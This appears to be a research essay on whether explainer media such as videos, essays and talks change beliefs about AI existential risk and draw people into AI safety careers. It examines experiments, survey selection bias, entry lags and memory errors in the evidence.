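*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether a short text would change experts' minds. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published NeurIPS papers, and about 10% responded. Of the 111 participants, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the study.

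Participants first rated how well they knew various terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. Field writes in the abstract that 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, and the true figure must be higher because the 63% includes people who had heard the name.

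Next, survey software randomly assigned each person one of four readings, each taking less than five minutes. Three were warnings: Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, was the baseline because it didn't discuss existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

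Views moved slightly towards greater concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Only 87 people continued past the reading. If they were evenly divided, each text had about 22 readers, so the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point on the five-point scale. A large effect is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. Participants found Russell's piece the most convincing of the four, although it had ranked only fifth of eight in the earlier ratings, which included stronger pieces.

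Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the alignment literature. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Causation could also run the other way, since people who consider the topic overblown have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The reading experiment does not clearly support Field's explanation, though reading one essay for five minutes does not make someone familiar with the literature.

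### Experiments with the general public

Larger experiments have used members of the public, who are closer to the audience for most explainer media. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American adults to read one of five sets of articles. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found little sign that it does. But the fifth set consisted of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI, and 97 people who read it passed a comprehension test.

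Afterward, those 97 viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, meaning how many times better the data fit a real change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These factors don't measure how far opinions moved. The researchers also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, so the wording could explain part of that change.

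The result was inconclusive for the belief that humans might lose control of AI. This belief is the most relevant to AI safety, so a frightening article can apparently worsen people's view of AI in general without clearly convincing them of the field's central argument. All these results compare the same people before and after reading, within a single session that averaged 38 minutes.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The experiments took place in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to a summary by DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. People were much more worried about immediate harms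 than about existential ones, even after seeing dramatic warnings. The experiments found no evidence for critics' fear that talk of extinction would draw attention away from problems such as biased algorithms.

Longer and more personal presentations may do more, especially for newcomers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

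| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event had no control group, and people who have just listened to an author may feel some pressure to agree. The audience was also unusual in that 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Still, it makes sense that people with little prior knowledge would change their views the most, and Field's experts, many of whom had worked in AI for years, barely changed theirs. If the pattern holds elsewhere, explainer media should have their largest effect on beliefs at or near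 people's first exposure to the topic.

Changing people's beliefs is also different from getting them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The team, which included staff of the Seismic Foundation and a campaigning agency, was looking for ways to build public pressure for regulation. A recruiter needs to win over far fewer people, and could reach a different conclusion from the same data. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people in AI safety are unusual in being motivated by warnings of extinction.

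### From a belief to a career

None of these studies measured whether anyone changed jobs. Gates came closest, with 51% of people reporting an effect on their beliefs but only 15% reporting any new action at work. A career change would take several more steps, such as finding a suitable problem, learning the background and getting a place or a salary.

Gates's interviews could still provide some evidence on careers. Conference authors usually have public websites and publication records, which Gates's team has already used to look up the interviewees' research areas. Someone could now use the same sources to check how many work on AI safety, and compare everyone Gates invited with uninvited authors from the same conferences. The two groups should have been similar at the start because Gates chose 92 of the interviewees at random. But the sample is small. If 3% of uninvited authors had moved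 into AI safety and the interviews had doubled that rate, about six of the 97 interviewees would have moved instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An experiment with videos would face the same problem on a larger scale. If one in 1,000 computer science students entered AI safety anyway, and watching a certain video doubled this to two in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 students who watched the video and as many who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to track the students for years. It would be much easier to study an earlier step, such as applying for an introductory AI safety course. If the video raised the share of students who applied from 1% to 2%, about 2,300 in each group would be enough, which in total is less than half the number of people Hoes and Gilardi recruited to read headlines.

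## Why the sources give different answers

Rob Miles's audience supplied about half the answers to one survey. Videos account for about 2% of first exposures in a second survey and don't appear in the published results of a third.

| Source | Who answered | How it reached them | Question | Period of entry | How video appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2020 and 2024 | People involved in EA | Links from EA organisations, blogs and other respondents | Where they first heard of EA, and what was important for getting involved | Any year up to the survey | 0.9% wrote in YouTube in 2020; about 1.8% chose a video other than a TED talk in 2024 |
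| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 217 people with promising careers | Advisers' recommendations | What most increased their positive impact | First exposure in 2015, on average | One TED talk, but no channel among the influences discussed |
| Coefficient Giving, 2023 | 329 people working on catastrophic risks or likely to | Partly through field-building organisations | Top four influences on their career | Influences mostly from 2020 to 2022 | No channel in the published table |
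| AI Safety Support, 2021 | People interested in AI safety careers | Shared as widely as possible | What was stopping them, and what would help | Many had not entered | About half of respondents came from Miles's audience |
| Apart Research, 2022 | Probably 70 people from the EA and rationality communities | Forums and a Facebook group | How they first heard of AI safety | Unpublished | Unpublished |
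| 80,000 Hours, user survey, 2022 | 2,138 users | Newsletter, podcast, advertisements and personal emails | Whether it had changed their careers, and how they first heard of 80,000 Hours | Up to 2022 | Some write-in answers named sponsored YouTubers, but there is no published count |
| 80,000 Hours, viewing records, 2025 | Viewers of AI in Context | YouTube | None | From July 2025 | 8.9 million views of one video, but no data on careers |
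| Abramovitch and Chen, 2025 | About 50 people, mostly in San Francisco | In person | Favourite AI safety YouTubers | Not recorded | Miles was the clear winner, and three people credited him with their careers |
| MATS, 2026 | 2,203 applicants | Application form | Past AI safety activities | Up to 2026 | No question about it |
| Gates, 2022 | 97 AI researchers | Mostly random selection | Whether an interview had changed their beliefs or work | Most had not entered | None, since the treatment was a conversation |

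These figures could all be right, because hardly any two measure the same thing. Some differences between the surveys could change a result by a few percentage points, and others tenfold.

### Who passes on the link

Suppose 10% of the people in a field entered it through one video channel. A survey recruits half its respondents from that channel's audience, and all of them name the channel as their entry point. The other half are typical of the field, so 10% of them name it too. The survey's estimate is then (50% × 100%) + (50% × 10%) = 55%, more than five times the true share.

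A survey that spreads through forums could instead underestimate a channel's share. If people who came in through the channel are half as likely as everyone else to see the link, the survey will get five responses from them, instead of ten, for every 90 from other people. Their measured share will be 5 ÷ 95, or about 5%. The result for the same channel can therefore be 5% or 55% even if everyone answers accurately.

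The 55% is an extreme case, because people who follow a channel often started somewhere else. In the 2020 EA Survey, for example, 25% of respondents had followed a link from 80,000 Hours. When Rethink Priorities excluded them, the share who had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours fell from 12.8% to around 8%. This implies that about 27% of the people who followed the link had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 35% for 80,000 Hours and 31% for the blog Astral Codex Ten.

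In these three cases, roughly three in ten of the people a source sent to the survey also named it as their first exposure. If that applied to the imaginary channel, the survey result would be (50% × 30%) + (50% × 10%) = 20%. This is still double the true share, but much closer to it than 55%. The proportion could be higher for Miles, who for years had little competition on YouTube, or lower if most of his followers already worked on the subject.

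Rethink Priorities can make this check because it records how people reach the survey. For example, *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* gave readers a separate link to pass on, with a tag in the address that marked it as shared. AI Safety Support apparently had no such tags, although a separate link for each channel would have been free. Its estimate for Miles's audience, quoted below *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, therefore depends on when the responses arrived.

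### Rare entrants among millions of viewers

The first AI in Context video had 8.9 million views by December 2025. If one in 100,000 of those views eventually led someone to work in AI safety, the video would bring in 89 new people, equal to about 8% of the field in 2025. Nobody has measured this rate, and the true one could be ten times higher or lower.

If each view came from a different person, a random sample of 1,000 viewers would have about a 1% chance of including any of the 89. A sample would need about 300,000 viewers for a 95% chance. But if all 89 joined a field of 1,100, a random sample of 329 people in the field, the size of Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, would include about 25 of them.

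This is why viewing records and surveys of the field can give different impressions of the same video. Someone who reads through comments or watches recordings of a few hundred visitors will mostly see people who lose interest, even if the video brings more people into the field than any other source. A survey of the field has the opposite problem, selection on the outcome, because it reaches only people who entered the field. It would find the 25 people who came through the video but would not show that 99,999 out of 100,000 views brought no one in.

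### How long a new channel stays invisible

On average, respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had first heard of EA or related ideas in 2015. Open Philanthropy concluded that after first hearing of the ideas, people often take two to four years to become involved enough for an adviser to recommend them.

Rational Animations started in February 2021. With the same delay, someone who discovered AI risk through its first film would have come to an adviser's attention between February 2023 and February 2025. A survey of established staff in February 2023 would therefore have found none of the channel's viewers, even if many were on their way into the field.

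Waiting until the end of 2023 would have helped only a little, because anyone who started watching after December 2021 would still have been too recent to count. If new viewers arrived at a steady rate and their delays were spread evenly between two and four years, the survey would have found about 6% or 7% of the eventual entrants who had started watching by the end of 2023. Coefficient Giving's actual 2023 survey probably did somewhat better, since it included promising people at the start of their careers.

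Staff who joined EA years ago also outnumber recent arrivals. In a comment on Open Philanthropy's method, the EA Survey team reported that about 20% of the EA organisation staff in its sample had joined EA after 2017. So even if a channel that started in 2018 had introduced every newcomer since then, only about a fifth of those staff could have named it as their introduction to EA.

AI safety has since grown much faster. The estimated number of full-time workers rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, so at least 700 of the 1,100 (64%) joined during that time. Most people now in the field were therefore not yet working in it when Open Philanthropy, AI Safety Support, Apart Research and 80,000 Hours ran their surveys. The older results may be quite accurate about the people they covered but describe today's field poorly.

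AI in Context is now at the stage Rational Animations was at in 2022. If people take two to four years to show up in a survey of this kind, the first people AI in Context introduced to AI risk would appear between July 2027 and July 2029.

### How well people remember where they heard something

Even a survey that reached the right people at the right time would depend on their memories. Psychologists have tested this kind of memory by asking people soon after a major news event how they heard about it, then asking again years later.

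*Phantom flashbulbs* (Neisser and Harsch, 1992), a study of how people learned of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion, describes one student, RT. In one account, RT was in a religion class when people walked in and started talking about the explosion. After class, RT watched a television programme and "got all the details from that". In the autumn of 1988, RT instead recalled being in a dormitory room with a roommate when a news flash came on, and gave every part of this memory the highest possible confidence rating. The New Yorker's *You Have No Idea What Happened* says that none of what RT remembered was accurate. This is slightly too harsh, because RT did watch television that day, after class.

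Someone who works on AI safety could plausibly make the same mistake as RT. As a student, they might hear from a classmate that AI could be dangerous, then watch a video that evening that explains why. Ten years later, they might remember the video because it had the details, but forget the classmate's comment.

RT is a single case, but such errors are common. *Long-Term Memory for the Terrorist Attack of September 11* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2009) cites a study by Schmolck, Buffalo and Squire of people's memories of how they heard the verdict in O. J. Simpson's murder trial. About 10% of the memories contained major distortions after 15 months, rising to over 40% after 32 months.

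Hirst and colleagues' own results were more encouraging. They ran three surveys, one week, 11 months and 35 months after the September 11 attacks, covering more than 3,000 people in seven American cities. Most of the analysis uses the 391 people who answered all three. People forgot less after the first year than during it, and they remembered where they had been and who had told them better than how they had felt. But what people recalled also became more stable after a year, and this would apply to mistakes too. Someone who misremembers how they found AI safety could give the same wrong answer in every survey, so consistent answers would not show that the memory is accurate.

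The pattern seems to last. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* reports a ten-year follow-up which found that, in the first three years, people forgot much about how they had learned of the attacks. Their memories changed little after that, though they remained overconfident. Media coverage and conversation helped to correct mistakes about the attacks themselves. Media coverage doesn't remind people how they first heard of AI risk, so a mistake about that is likely to remain.

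These studies all concern shocking events that everyone can date. Most people's introduction to AI risk is much less dramatic, so they may remember it less well and be less confident in the memory. Hirst and colleagues cite research by Talarico and Rubin, who found that over several months people forgot how they had heard of the September 11 attacks about as fast as they forgot ordinary events, but lost confidence only in the ordinary memories. If people lose confidence in their memories of first hearing about AI risk, as they do with ordinary memories, many respondents will know that they are guessing, and a survey with an "I don't remember" option will get better answers from the rest.

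In one set of 2,473 EA Survey responses, six people's answers implied that they had come to EA through 80,000 Hours in 2009 or 2010, before it existed. Checking dates this way detects only impossible answers, so it would miss someone who met EA through a friend in 2016 and now names 80,000 Hours. Respondents also confuse related organisations with one another, so some probably confuse Miles's own channel with Computerphile.

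YouTube keeps a dated history of what signed-in users watch, unless they delete it or set it to expire. A survey could ask a few dozen volunteers to answer from memory and then check their answers against that history. The history wouldn't include a conversation with a classmate, but it could show that someone who remembers watching a video in 2017 actually watched it in 2019.

### What people report and what links record

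Businesses have the same problem with the question "How did you hear about us?", and some compare the answers with records of which link or telephone number a customer used. The published examples are weak evidence because most come from companies that sell ways of measuring advertising, but they are useful because they disagree.

Recast's *'How did you hear about us?' survey* recommends asking customers how they heard about a company. It cites a 12-month study by the marketing firm Refine Labs, which found a 90% gap between what tracking software recorded and what customers reported for social media, podcasts and word of mouth. If a customer hears about a product on a podcast, searches for it a week later and clicks on the first result, the software records a search rather than the podcast.

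WhatConverts' *Why "How Did You Hear About Us?" Is a Useless Question* argues for tracking where enquiries come from instead of relying on people's answers. One WhatConverts client, an advertising agency, gave each offline advertisement its own telephone number and web address. It found that some of the most valuable enquiries came from advertisements that patients never mentioned when asked.

Tracking data and survey answers can both be true even when they differ. Tracking reliably detects the last step but usually misses anything that happened away from the link, while people report what they remember. Suppose someone watches AI in Context in August, talks about it with a friend in October, and searches for 80,000 Hours in January to apply for career advice. The website would record a search, while the applicant might say "a friend" or "YouTube". If 80,000 Hours kept both the record and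 the answer, it could see how often they differed, but not whether the applicant would have found the site without the video.

### Which way the errors run

Surveys that rely on memory could overstate or understate the influence of video. People may credit a memorable presenter such as Miles for something they actually learned from an article or a less memorable channel. They can easily forget a short video with no presenter that they watched years before a fellowship and that had no immediate consequences. People also retell the story of how they entered the field, and "I saw this video when I was 15" is a better story than "it came up a few times".

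Because most people first heard of the field somewhere other than a video, a small rate of false memories among them can cancel out a lot of forgetting among those who did start with a video. As an invented example, suppose that ten of every 100 people in a field first heard of it from a video, and four of them have forgotten. If 5% of the other 90 wrongly remember a video, they add 4.5 people, and the survey result is 10.5%. That is close to the true 10%, but more than 40% of the people counted first heard of the field another way. If 1% of the 90 make that mistake, the result is about 7%, and if 10% do, it is 15%.

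Answers about influence may be distorted in a similar way. Open Philanthropy considered the view that people generally overestimate how much particular events shaped their lives, especially less obvious ones such as a literature class that made them more empathetic. A survey that counts only the largest influences would leave out much of this exaggeration, but it would also leave out every video that helped only a little. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether people overestimate influence in this way, and gave its four measures about equal weight.

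### First exposure, top influence and what neither measures

A source can rank high for first exposure and low for influence just because of when people encounter it. People often first hear about AI safety from something brief that reaches those outside the field, such as a news article or a video. Conferences rank low for first exposure and high for influence because most people who attend are already interested.

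Part of the difference comes from counting. Each respondent to the 2024 EA Survey gave one first exposure but ticked 3.7 important factors on average, so nearly every source looks more popular on the second question. Dividing by 3.7 gives each source's approximate share of all the ticks:

| Source, 2024 | Share of first exposures | Called it important | Share of all ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 17.9% | 45% | 12% |
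| 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 59.2% | 16% |
| Podcasts | about 7% | about 21% | about 6% |
| GiveWell | about 4% | 34.2% | 9% |

Podcasts make up a slightly smaller share of the ticks than of first exposures, even though they seem to triple in importance. GiveWell's share of the ticks is more than twice its share of first exposures. Explainer videos could follow either pattern. Someone who has watched a channel monthly for three years may think of it much as others think of a podcast, while someone who saw one video at school may not tick it.

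The categories a survey uses also affect the ranking. In the 2020 survey, books, blogs and similar works received 20–30% of the credit, depending on the measure, when Open Philanthropy compared them only with organisations and discussion groups. When it added conversations and other direct contact with specific people, the works' share fell to roughly 15% on the one measure that allowed the comparison. Videos will therefore tend to appear less influential in a survey that offers "a friend" as an answer than in one that doesn't.

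Neither question measures counterfactual influence. Open Philanthropy came closest to asking about it. It told respondents not to worry about replaceability when listing what had mattered, and said a later question would ask whether another event could have had a similar effect. But its four published measures use only the lists and ratings.

The ranking could change a great deal if it accounted for whether people would have heard of AI risk anyway. Suppose 30 people truthfully say that they first heard of AI risk from one channel, but YouTube would soon have shown 20 of them a similar video from another. The first channel made a difference to at most ten people, and the second gets no credit for the 20 it would have reached.

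A first exposure to AI risk has probably also become easier to replace over time. A teenager who missed a Computerphile video in 2015 might not have come across the subject for years. By mid-2025 AI risk was often in the news, so a teenager who missed a video would probably have heard about the subject elsewhere. If surveys in 2015 and 2025 had both found that 10% of newcomers first heard of AI risk from a video, the 2015 videos would probably have had more counterfactual influence.
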